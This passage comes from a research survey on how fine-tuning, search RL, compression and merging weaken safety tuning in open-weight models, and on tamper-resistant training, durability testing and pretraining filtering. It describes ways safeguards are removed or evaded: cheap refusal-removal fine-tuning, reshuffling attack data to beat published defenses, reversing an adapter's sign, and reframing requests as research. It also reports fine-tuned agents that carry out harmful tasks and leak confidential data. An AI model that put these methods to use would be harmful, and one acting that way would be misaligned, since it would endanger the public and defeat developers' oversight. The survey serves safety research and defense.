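Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that are now long out of date, Meta's Llama 2 7B and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, on public collections of ordinary requests and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5 for harm. Both models gave more harmful replies after this training, though the effect was smaller than after training on deliberately harmful examples. Qi and colleagues suggested that a model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that data which reward only helpfulness may push it away from caution.

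Fine-tuning on very little data can undo safety tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples. Before the fine-tuning, the models complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a test. Afterwards, the worst affected model complied with 85.7% of them. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so the damage would hardly show in daily use. However, Guo and colleagues had done at least some of the safety tuning themselves, and a large developer's tuning might be harder to undo.

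Results for publicly shared fine-tuned models are more mixed. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested such models on 15 benchmarks and scored them from 0 to 100. Eight Llama 3.2 1B models scored on average 4.9 points lower on harmful requests than Meta's instruction-tuned version, with differences ranging from a gain of 6.2 points to a loss of 17.5. The largest loss was for Meta's base model, which is not a fine-tune of the instruction-tuned version. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Four models derived from Qwen3 1.7B scored slightly higher on harmful requests than the original but refused far more harmless ones.

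Three of these models were trained further to call tools. Two became less safe on harmful requests, by 1.1 and 5.7 points. The third became safer by 18.5 points, but its score for accepting harmless requests fell by 29.7. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models, including some whose makers had deliberately weakened the refusals, so the averages do not describe public fine-tunes in general. The scores are also rough, because the three judge models all agreed on only 22% of the replies.

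### Fine-tuning on web and coding tasks

Agent training data differs from these chat datasets because nearly every example shows a model acting on a request. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect of training on such data in three small open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on benign records of successful web navigation and another on benign coding tasks, then measured how many ordinary and harmful tasks each copy completed. Each cell gives the figures before and after training.

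| Model and training | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 72% → 72% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 23% → 73% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70% → 85% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |

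Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but fewer refusals only partly explain the increase. On the web tasks, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5 refused slightly more often after training. Before training, they rarely refused and usually failed at harmful tasks because they were bad at using websites.

The figures for Llama on the web give a rough estimate of how much greater skill and fewer refusals each added to harmful completions. Of 63 harmful tasks, the original model refused 20, completed 15 and failed at 28. The trained model refused 5, completed 39 and failed at 19. Among the tasks it did not refuse, its success rate rose from 35% to 67%. If it had still refused 20 tasks and completed 67% of the other 43, it would have completed about 29. Greater skill therefore accounts for roughly 14 of the 24 additional completions, and fewer refusals for the other 10.

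Llama's coding results are clearer evidence of lost safety. Its success on ordinary tasks did not change, but it completed about 50% more harmful tasks and almost stopped refusing. The closed models that Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned through their providers' services also refused fewer harmful coding tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate fell from 20% to 3%, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 40% to 37%.

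### Reinforcement learning for search

A model's actions can also become less safe while its refusals in conversation stay the same. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 3B to answer factual questions with a search tool, rewarding correct final answers in the right format. They then gave the models harmful requests and had another model score the refusal, the whole answer and each search query, converting the scores to a 0–100 scale.

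Under normal conditions, search training seemed to do no damage. The Qwen model's refusal score rose from 91.8 to 92.5, and the Llama model's from 96.2 to 97.1. When someone asked how to launder money, for example, a trained model would refuse and search for the legal consequences of money laundering. An ordinary refusal test would have found no loss, although the trained Llama model still sent harmful queries to the web in 57% of cases.

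Yang and colleagues then added a diagnostic condition, in which the model starts a search before writing any refusal. In this condition, the models' queries scored up to 68.6% lower for safety after search training than before it. In the money laundering example, the original model ran one safe search and stopped, while the trained model ran three harmful searches about different steps of the process. Users can create this condition through an ordinary chat window, and a company might create it by accident if its harness makes the model search before it answers.

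Yang and colleagues attribute the change to the reward. A query that closely follows the question tends to find the answer, and since all the training questions were harmless, training never rewarded the models for turning a request into something safer. The models learned to search for what the user had asked, and they did the same with harmful requests once a search was under way. The effect appeared with two reinforcement-learning algorithms and was larger with GRPO than with the older PPO. Yang and colleagues ran each of their 16 training set-ups only once and tested no tools other than search.

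### Synthetic records of tool use

Both of these studies measure how a model responds to harmful requests. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, studied harm that nobody requested. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on trajectories written by another model, then ran the trained models through a scenario from Anthropic's tests of agent misbehaviour. In the scenario, an agent with a goal of its own can leak confidential information.

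Some of the training trajectories contained hostile actions. In one, an agent assigned to analyse students' quiz answers also lowers the priority of an unrelated program on the same computer so that its own work runs faster. Dixit made a second version of this dataset by removing every such action, and a third by asking for harmless trajectories from the start. Each dataset had about 1,000 examples.

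| Training data | Runs in which the model leaked |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Trajectories with hostile actions | 24.9% |
| The same trajectories with hostile actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |

Removing the hostile actions made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the instruction to write hostile behaviour had left traces throughout the trajectories, perhaps in the choice of tools or the order of the calls, though the study did not establish which. A company that buys synthetic training data and searches it for harmful steps could therefore find none and still end up with a model that leaks more often. Even training on trajectories that were harmless from the start more than doubled the leak rate, whichever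 of the two models wrote them.

Each percentage comes from 1,000 runs of a single prompt, so chance explains little of the difference, but another scenario could give quite different results. The same test suite also measures blackmail, which stayed below 3% for every model, and none of the models schemed in a separate set of tests. Scores on general safety benchmarks fell by similar amounts after all the kinds of training, so they would not have shown which models had become more likely to leak.

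### A study in which safety lasted

Plaut expected the same pattern but found a different one. His experiments use ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. A language model gives each trajectory separate scores for safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 3.

All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested did badly on safety before he trained them. Their average scores ranged from 0.90 to 1.80 across the models and two evaluators. GPT-5 scored 2.62 with one evaluator and 2.28 with the other, but GPT-4.1, an older closed model, did no better than the best open-weight ones. The main fault was acting too hastily. In one task, the agent is told to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but isn't given the new dose. Qwen2.5 7B looked up the current prescription, guessed 1,500 milligrams twice a day, and entered it.

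Since the models had so little safe behaviour to lose, Plaut first added some. He used DPO on pairs of trajectories, training on half of the tasks and testing on the other half. After this training, Qwen2.5 7B asked the user to confirm the new dose. He then trained the safer models a second time, for helpfulness alone, and measured how much of the added safety survived:

persistence = [ safety(S, then H) − safety(H only) ] / [ safety(S only) − safety(H only) ]

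S stands for safety training and H for helpfulness training. A persistence of 1 means that helpfulness training did not reduce the model's safety, and 0 means that the model ended up no safer than one given only helpfulness training. For Phi 4, with β at 0.05, the average safety score is 2.66 after safety training only, 1.55 after helpfulness training only, and 2.39 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The persistence is therefore (2.39 − 1.55) / (2.66 − 1.55), or 0.76.

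When Plaut trained for safety first and helpfulness second, 64% to 105% of the added safety remained across four models and two values of β, with an average of 84%. When Plaut reversed the order, almost none of the difference in helpfulness remained.

The safer models were also less helpful, and the changes in the two scores were linearly related across all the training set-ups (R² = 0.77). At β = 0.05, for example, safety training raised Llama 3.1 8B's safety score from 1.20 to 2.46 and cut its helpfulness from 2.26 to 1.11. An agent that refuses everything typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, so part of the gain may come from doing less. The training data contained examples of better strategies, such as using the tools to find missing facts before acting, but the models didn't learn them, even when Plaut trained for safety and helpfulness at once.

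### Why the studies disagree

Plaut mostly measures care with legitimate requests, whereas Hahm and Yang and their colleagues measure responses to harmful ones. Training for helpfulness discourages care less than it discourages refusal, because an agent that asks for the missing dose still typically gets 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, while one that refuses gets 0. Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behaviour may overlap enough in these tasks for a model to be good at both after safety training.

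The models' starting points also differ. Hahm and colleagues tested what remained of the developers' own safety tuning, most of which is conversation, in models that refused no more than about 40% of the harmful agent tasks before further training. Plaut tested fresh safety training on the same kind of tasks and tools that he used for the final measurements. A company that downloads a model and trains it on its own records is in the situation Hahm and colleagues tested, unless it adds safety training for agents.

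Plaut's helpfulness training may also have been too weak to test the added safety, since training that hardly improves a skill may leave safety intact simply because it changes the model little. He mentions this possibility and has not ruled it out, and his published scores give it some support. At β = 0.05, helpfulness training alone changed the four original models' helpfulness by between −0.3 and +0.1 points on the 3-point scale. In the models that had already had safety training, it raised helpfulness by between 0.06 and 0.32 points. By comparison, Hahm and colleagues' web training multiplied Llama's success rate on ordinary tasks by nine.

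Most of the models in these studies have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest, Llama 3.3 70B in Dixit's study, dates from 2024. None of the studies fine-tuned a model close to Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo, so neither the damage nor the persistence has been measured in the open-weight models that lead at the end of 2026.

### Proposed causes

One explanation is that agent training changes how the model begins its answers. In Hahm and colleagues' web test, every refusal by the original Llama 3.1 8B began with "I cannot", and an answer that begins this way will usually continue as a refusal. Agent training consists of replies that begin with an action, so it makes the model more likely to begin with an action for every request. If safety tuning mostly changed the first few tokens, a small shift in their probabilities can undo much of it.

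Guo and colleagues measured this shift inside the model. At each layer they compared how strongly the model favours words that begin a refusal with how strongly it favours words that begin a compliant answer:

margin = (highest score of any refusal word) − (highest score of any compliance word)

When the safe model receives a harmful request, the score for refusal overtakes the score for compliance in the last layers, and the model refuses. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusal score still rises from layer to layer, but the compliance score rises earlier and further, so refusal never overtakes it. When Guo and colleagues copied internal activations from one model into the other, those from the last layer had the most influence on whether the model refused. The fine-tuned model evidently still detects harmful requests, but this no longer determines its answer. Hahm and colleagues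 similarly found that their trained agents still reacted internally to phrases such as "hacking tools" in requests that they went on to carry out.

A second explanation is that a model stays mostly safe until its weights have moved a certain distance, then becomes unsafe soon after. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained one copy of a model on harmful examples and subtracted the original weights from the result to get a "danger direction". They then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly and measured at each step how far the weights had moved along that direction. The distance rose quickly to about 6 while a safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. After that the movement slowed, but the score fell to below 1.0. These results fit this explanation. If it is right, a company that tests its assistant halfway through training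 and finds it safe can't assume that the second half will do equally little harm.

Wang and colleagues also use the danger direction to score each training example by how far it would push the weights along that direction. They report that the scores predict how much damage a set of examples will do, so a company could drop the riskiest ones. Guo and colleagues are more doubtful about selection, having found that examples did similar damage whether they conflicted strongly with safety training, conflicted weakly or were chosen at random. The two groups define risk differently, so both results may hold, but the second suggests that removing a few unusual examples will not protect a model.

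The third proposed cause is overlap between the new training data and the data used for safety tuning. Wang and colleagues and Han and Takahashi both cite earlier research in which safety suffered more when the two were similar. This is compatible with Plaut's suggestion that an overlap between safe and helpful behaviour protects safety, because Plaut is describing overlap in goals, not data. Training on similar prompts can change the same part of the model to produce a different answer, but when the safe answer is also the helpful one, training for either goal reinforces it. A company can rarely check for overlap in the data, because few developers publish their safety examples.

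### Repairs during training

The simplest repair is to add safety examples to the new training data or to train on them afterwards. Guo and colleagues found that a few examples restored refusals, which is consistent with the model still recognising harmful requests. They also tested two ways to reduce the loss of refusals during training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, while ASAM steers training towards weights that still work well after small changes. Both methods protected refusals when there was little training data, but less so as the data grew.

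Yang and colleagues changed the reward for their search models. Before training, they compared the original model's internal state at the start of harmful and harmless searches, which gave them a direction associated with harmful queries. During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads each attempt up to the point where a search begins, and the reward becomes

reward = task reward − λ × max(0, similarity to the harmful direction)

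With λ at 16, a similarity of 0.04 incurs a penalty of 0.64 points. Only about one in ten harmless training queries had a similarity above zero, but this was enough to return the safety of the queries under the diagnostic condition to the original model's level within 200 training steps. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly, and the method used 0.3% more computing. It needs no harmful training examples. When Yang and colleagues trained on harmful requests alone, with the penalty and no task reward, the models stopped searching or sent meaningless queries.

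Yang and colleagues tested the repaired models only under the condition that had exposed the problem, so an attacker who knows about the penalty might find another way around it. The method also has to run during reinforcement learning, which suits a company that trains its own search agent but not one that downloads a trained agent.

### Repairs to a finished model

A company that controls the harness can write the first words of the model's answer. When Hahm and colleagues made every answer from the web-trained Llama begin with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks. But its success rate on ordinary web tasks fell from 22% to 10%, and the coding model's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 84% to 47%.

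They therefore had a language model propose 100 openings and kept the one with the best combined score for refusing harmful tasks and completing harmless ones. Across the models, this raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on coding tasks, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by about 2 points. The coding version of Llama still refused only 36% of harmful tasks. Text placed at the start of the answer produced refusals on 79% of the harmful web tasks, compared with 14% for text optimised the same way but placed at the end of the user's message.

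Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter, published in November 2026, changes the weights without any training. They run the original instruction-tuned model on harmful and harmless prompts and subtract the average internal states, which gives a safety direction v for each layer. For a layer with weight matrix W, the adapter then adds

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

The adapter multiplies the part of the layer's output that points along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. With λ at 0.2, a component of 3.0 becomes 3.6. Finding the directions for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single older processor, and the same adapter fits every model fine-tuned from the same base model. The company can also detach it.

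In the table below, the first number in each cell is the average change from the original model to its fine-tuned versions, and the second is the further change that the adapter causes. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Original model | Harmful requests | Hacking requests | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −4.9, then +8.5 | −4.8, then +2.9 | +2.6, then −2.1 | −9.5, then 0.0 |
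| Qwen3 1.7B | +0.7, then +3.5 | −2.3, then +9.0 | −20.1, then −1.9 | −9.2, then +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.4, then +1.3 | −8.4, then +3.9 | −3.8, then −4.4 | −13.4, then +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −2.3, then +5.6 | +0.1, then +3.1 | −3.5, then −7.6 | −8.5, then −2.5 |

The adapter made all four groups safer on average, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests, especially in the two larger groups. For the models based on Qwen3.5 27B, the average over the four columns fell slightly. Three of the eight models derived from Llama 3.2 1B also got worse overall. For one of these, using ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts turned a loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5, so the choice of prompts can matter as much as the method. Han and Takahashi did not test the adapter against attackers who adapt to it. They warn that anyone can reverse the adapter's sign to weaken refusals, and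 propose controlling who gets the files.

Another kind of repair acts only when an answer looks dangerous. Gan, Li and Luo (2026) propose one, called CREST, in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*. CREST lets a specialised model write a few tokens, then checks the model's internal state for signs of harm. If it finds any, it shifts that state for the next 50 tokens along a safety direction supplied by a second, general-purpose model. On 351 programming tasks, the share of insecure code from a coding model fell from 18% to 14%. For a mathematics model, the share of safe responses rose from 92% to 96%. Scores for ordinary ability hardly changed, and answers took 1.3 times as long.

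Both gains are small enough that they might shrink in a larger test. The study's third model, which specialises in medicine, refused 99% of unsafe medical requests before any repair, and CREST left that figure unchanged. Specialisation evidently does not always make a model unsafe, so a company should measure how much safety a model has lost before paying to repair it. Gan and colleagues tested conversation and code writing, but not agents with tools or jailbreaks.

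### Compression and merging

Companies often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, usually by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Plaut's tables happen to include a small test of how this affects safety, because he ran Qwen3 32B in both an 8-bit and a 4-bit version. The stronger compression made no clear difference. With the model's reasoning switched on, the two versions' safety scores were 1.69 and 1.73 from one evaluator and 1.31 and 1.35 from the other. With reasoning off, the 4-bit version scored slightly lower, by 0.06 and 0.04.

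This is thin evidence that compression is safe. Plaut did not run the uncompressed model, so the results would not reveal any damage that both versions share. The model also scored poorly throughout, so it had little safety to lose, and ToolEmu contains few requests that an agent should refuse. Pruning, another way to shrink a model, removes weights altogether. Han and Takahashi cite earlier work in which pruning damaged safety tuning, but they also list a repair method that prunes a fine-tuned model to restore its safety. The effect of pruning seems to depend on which weights are removed.

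Merging combines the weights of several models by adding or averaging them, without further training, and can transfer safety behaviour from one model to another. When Wang and colleagues added multiples of their danger direction to a model's weights, the model became steadily less safe. Adding multiples of a corresponding safety direction made it steadily safer.

RESTA, an older repair method, is designed to use this effect. It subtracts the weights of an unsafe version of a model from those of the safe original, and adds a fraction of the difference to a fine-tuned model. Han and Takahashi applied it at half strength to the eight models derived from Llama 3.2 1B. The models' average score on harmful requests rose by 5.9 points, compared with 8.5 with the adapter. The models also accepted slightly more harmless requests than before, while the adapter made them accept fewer.

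These results come from merges designed to change safety. A company that merges two ordinary fine-tuned models, such as one good at email and one good at spreadsheets, combines any safety gains or losses along with the skills. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Han and Takahashi measured how such a merge affects an agent's refusals.

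## Deliberate removal of safeguards and attempts to prevent it

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone standard safety training within dozens of steps, where a step is one update of the weights from a small batch of examples. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites researchers who cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1% for less than $200. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

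Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, altered 21 open-weight models in nine ways, two of which used only harmless data. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. They counted an alteration only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a badly damaged model may comply with every request but be of little use to a criminal. Without this condition, one model's accuracy on that test fell from 59% to 18%. Even with the condition, at least one kind of alteration raised every model's score for harmful answers above 0.74.

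Those 21 models have at most 8 billion parameters. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93, so greater size gave no protection in that range.

### Durability

Because enough training can undo any safeguard, researchers ask how much it takes. Durability is the training budget that a safeguard withstands before it stops working. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare this with the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating specifies the tools as well as the time, and a durability figure likewise means little without a description of the attacks. In symbols,

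durability = min B(a), over all attacks a

where B(a) is the smallest budget with which attack a defeats the safeguard and leaves the model useful. The cheapest successful attack sets the value. A tester who has tried ten attacks knows the cheapest of those ten, and an eleventh can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged. Tests can therefore make a safeguard look more durable than it is, but not less.

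The developer has to commit to one defence before release. Attackers can then study the model in private, try many approaches and keep whichever works. An attack that fails once may also succeed by chance on another run. The developer cannot patch the copies that attackers already hold.

Researchers usually count an attack's budget in steps, although one study's step may cover several times as much text as another's. Casper and colleagues note that an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, adds that an attacker can get help with the engineering from a capable AI model. A defence that relies on attackers lacking skill would then do little more than make attacks more expensive.

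### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI measured how dangerous the model could become if attackers modified it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers usually report how often the released version refuses, while a determined attacker would modify that version first. They therefore modified the model as such an attacker might, assuming a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

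OpenAI first made a helpful-only variant of gpt-oss-120b that, unlike the released version, refused almost nothing. The variant kept its general ability. OpenAI also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas in which the company tracks severe risks. It left out the third, AI that improves itself, because the model was far from dangerous there.

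Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below that level too. For biology, the researchers also tested three existing open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

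| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
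| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

In biology, part of the gain came from removing refusals. The released model scored zero on the long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the altered model scored above the human experts. The altered model still scored below the experts at finding errors in lab protocols.

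The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The argument assumes that someone will remove the model's refusals, so it depends on how the altered model compares with other models.

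Wallace and colleagues did not train the other open-weight models in the same way as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But their training data were limited and their harness was simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. They also warn against judging a release only by how much it adds to existing models. If every developer compares its model with the last open release, a series of small increases could make open models dangerous without any single increase looking significant.

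Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. In British and American government tests from July 2026, cited by CTC Sentinel, Kimi K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the most capable American systems completed 28.5. OpenAI's 2025 tests used different simulated networks, but neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of them without hints. A model like Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the best public closed models, so its developer can hardly argue that it is weaker than o3. The developer would have to show that the altered model is safe in absolute terms, or that it adds little to what people can already download.

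Few developers publish such a test. Casper and colleagues examined the documents of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025 and found one reported only for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a later test of the company's Inkling models, with a similar result. According to the CTC Sentinel article, no major open-weight release is known to have a published test of this kind, but OpenAI's gpt-oss study is one.

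### How altered models behave

The CTC Sentinel article reports the first results of a benchmark built by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet. In the pilot, 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, gave nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism. Each request was a single message with no jailbreak and no second attempt. Two of the models were copies of open-weight models that third parties had altered and posted on public download sites.

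The altered models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of the answers were full refusals. Another 15% began with a warning or refusal but then gave the content, so a test of only the opening words would have counted them as safe.

Attackers can also get harmful answers without removing safeguards. Changing a request's stated purpose from causing harm to doing research, while keeping the technical content the same, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security, planning by agents and autonomous operations. An attacker may gain little from altering the model for requests of the latter kind.

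Tech Against Terrorism found that about a third of the models' answers gave real help beyond what an agent found through equivalent web searches. The comparison tested the common objection that terrorists could find the same information with a search engine. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. None of the models had tools, so the pilot did not test how well an altered model would carry out a harmful task as an agent. Altered models can also lose ability, and a model that agrees to everything may still give poor answers.

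Some developers build a hidden signature, or watermark, into a model to help people identify copies from third parties. Casper and colleagues report that compression, fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks undetectable. Statistical methods can test with little computation whether two given models share an origin, but tracing every model on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons.

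### Training a model to resist tampering

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in making open-weight models safer, in five areas: training data, training methods, tests of altered models, staged release, and tracing models after release. They surveyed ten model families and found no developer that reported training its models to resist tampering, though developers may do this without reporting it.

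The aim of tamper-resistant training is to find weights from which hostile fine-tuning makes little progress. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, propose a method called TAR. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats four steps:

1. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for several steps.
2. The developer measures how unsafe the altered copy has become.
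3. Training adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less harm.
4. A second part of the loss keeps the original model useful for ordinary work.

If θ stands for the weights, training minimises

λ₁ × average harm( attack(θ) ) + λ₂ × lost ability(θ)

The average is over many simulated attacks, and the two constants set the balance between resistance and usefulness. The choice of harm measure matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximized the attacker's training error, the error rose in the first few steps, but the attacker then quickly recovered. They got better results by training the model so that its altered copy stayed uncertain about the hazardous material, which hindered the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

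The early claims for such methods were too strong. Tamirisa and colleagues at first reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but claimed only hundreds in their revised paper. The developers of a similar method, RepNoise, reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi and colleagues repeated the RepNoise test with the developers' own model and software, but put the attacker's training examples in random order and ran the attack five times. Under two of the settings they tried, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as one without the defence. With the original fixed order, they reproduced the published result. TAR had the same weakness. A defence can therefore look strong in a single run, but an attacker can run the attack again.

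Casper and colleagues conclude that the best methods for preventing the removal of safeguards withstand only several hundred training steps when outside testers attack them, although the methods' developers often report resistance to thousands of examples or more. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Hossain and colleagues found the same problem in 2026. TAR lowered the worst harm score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 0.88 to 0.76, but accuracy on the general test fell from about 45% to 18%. About 8 points of that fall came from incorrectly formatted answers, and the rest from wrong ones. They also applied seven defences to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

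Some defences helped against a much weaker attack that used little training and a small share of harmful data. After careful tuning, a method called Booster cut the harm score of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama 3 base model, it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such a defence might protect a company that fine-tunes on a few harmful records by mistake, but would not stop a determined attacker.

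### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can also try to prevent the model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the pretraining data. They targeted biological knowledge related to weapons and measured it with a public set of questions that are not themselves dangerous.

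Their full filter has two stages. The first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. About 92% of pretraining documents pass this stage and are not checked further. A small language model then checks the flagged documents and removes those it classifies as hazardous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the main model. Their strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, including much harmless science.

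The filtered models knew far less about the target topics, with no measured loss in unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on hazardous text, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous material.

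O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much, and their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Their tests also used multiple-choice questions and fairly weak models without instruction tuning. Other attacks might well recover the knowledge more quickly.

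Filtering does not help if someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard to answer without a certain scientific abstract but easy with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, and an agent's search tool could supply the same text. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with the question.

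How a developer filters the data also matters. When OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, it also roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models performed about equally well in biology.

Two studies from 2026 extend this work, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much retraining when individual medical tokens had been removed from the data as it did after unlearning. Removing whole documents raised the retraining needed to only 1.5 times that for unlearning,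 a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found with different models and tests. Filtering's lead over unlearning grew with model size, but larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training. The figures for small models may therefore overstate how long filtering would protect a leading model.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further by suppressing the knowledge during pretraining, alternating normal training on filtered data with updates that make the model worse at predicting medical text. To make a 1-billion-parameter model predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many medical tokens as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, though this trade-off improved with model size. However, the 1-billion-parameter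 model has about a thousandth as many parameters as Amazon's Ergo.

### Missing knowledge and unwanted behaviour

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data may be a more durable safeguard than training the model to refuse, because an attacker has to supply what is missing. A model trained to refuse a question may still contain the answer, and a little fine-tuning can recover it. If the relevant documents were never in the training data, the attacker has to find text that contains many separate facts and train the model on it. Thinking Machines makes a similar argument about biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental results that a model cannot easily infer.

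Research on filtering out toxic text supports this distinction. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without such text were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. A model can learn those tendencies from many kinds of text.

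The distinction is less clear for cybersecurity, because finding a flaw in order to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding it in order to attack. So Casper and colleagues consider whether filtering can limit hacking skills without also removing useful ones an open question. Thinking Machines adds that a model with strong general reasoning might work out some of what the developer removed.

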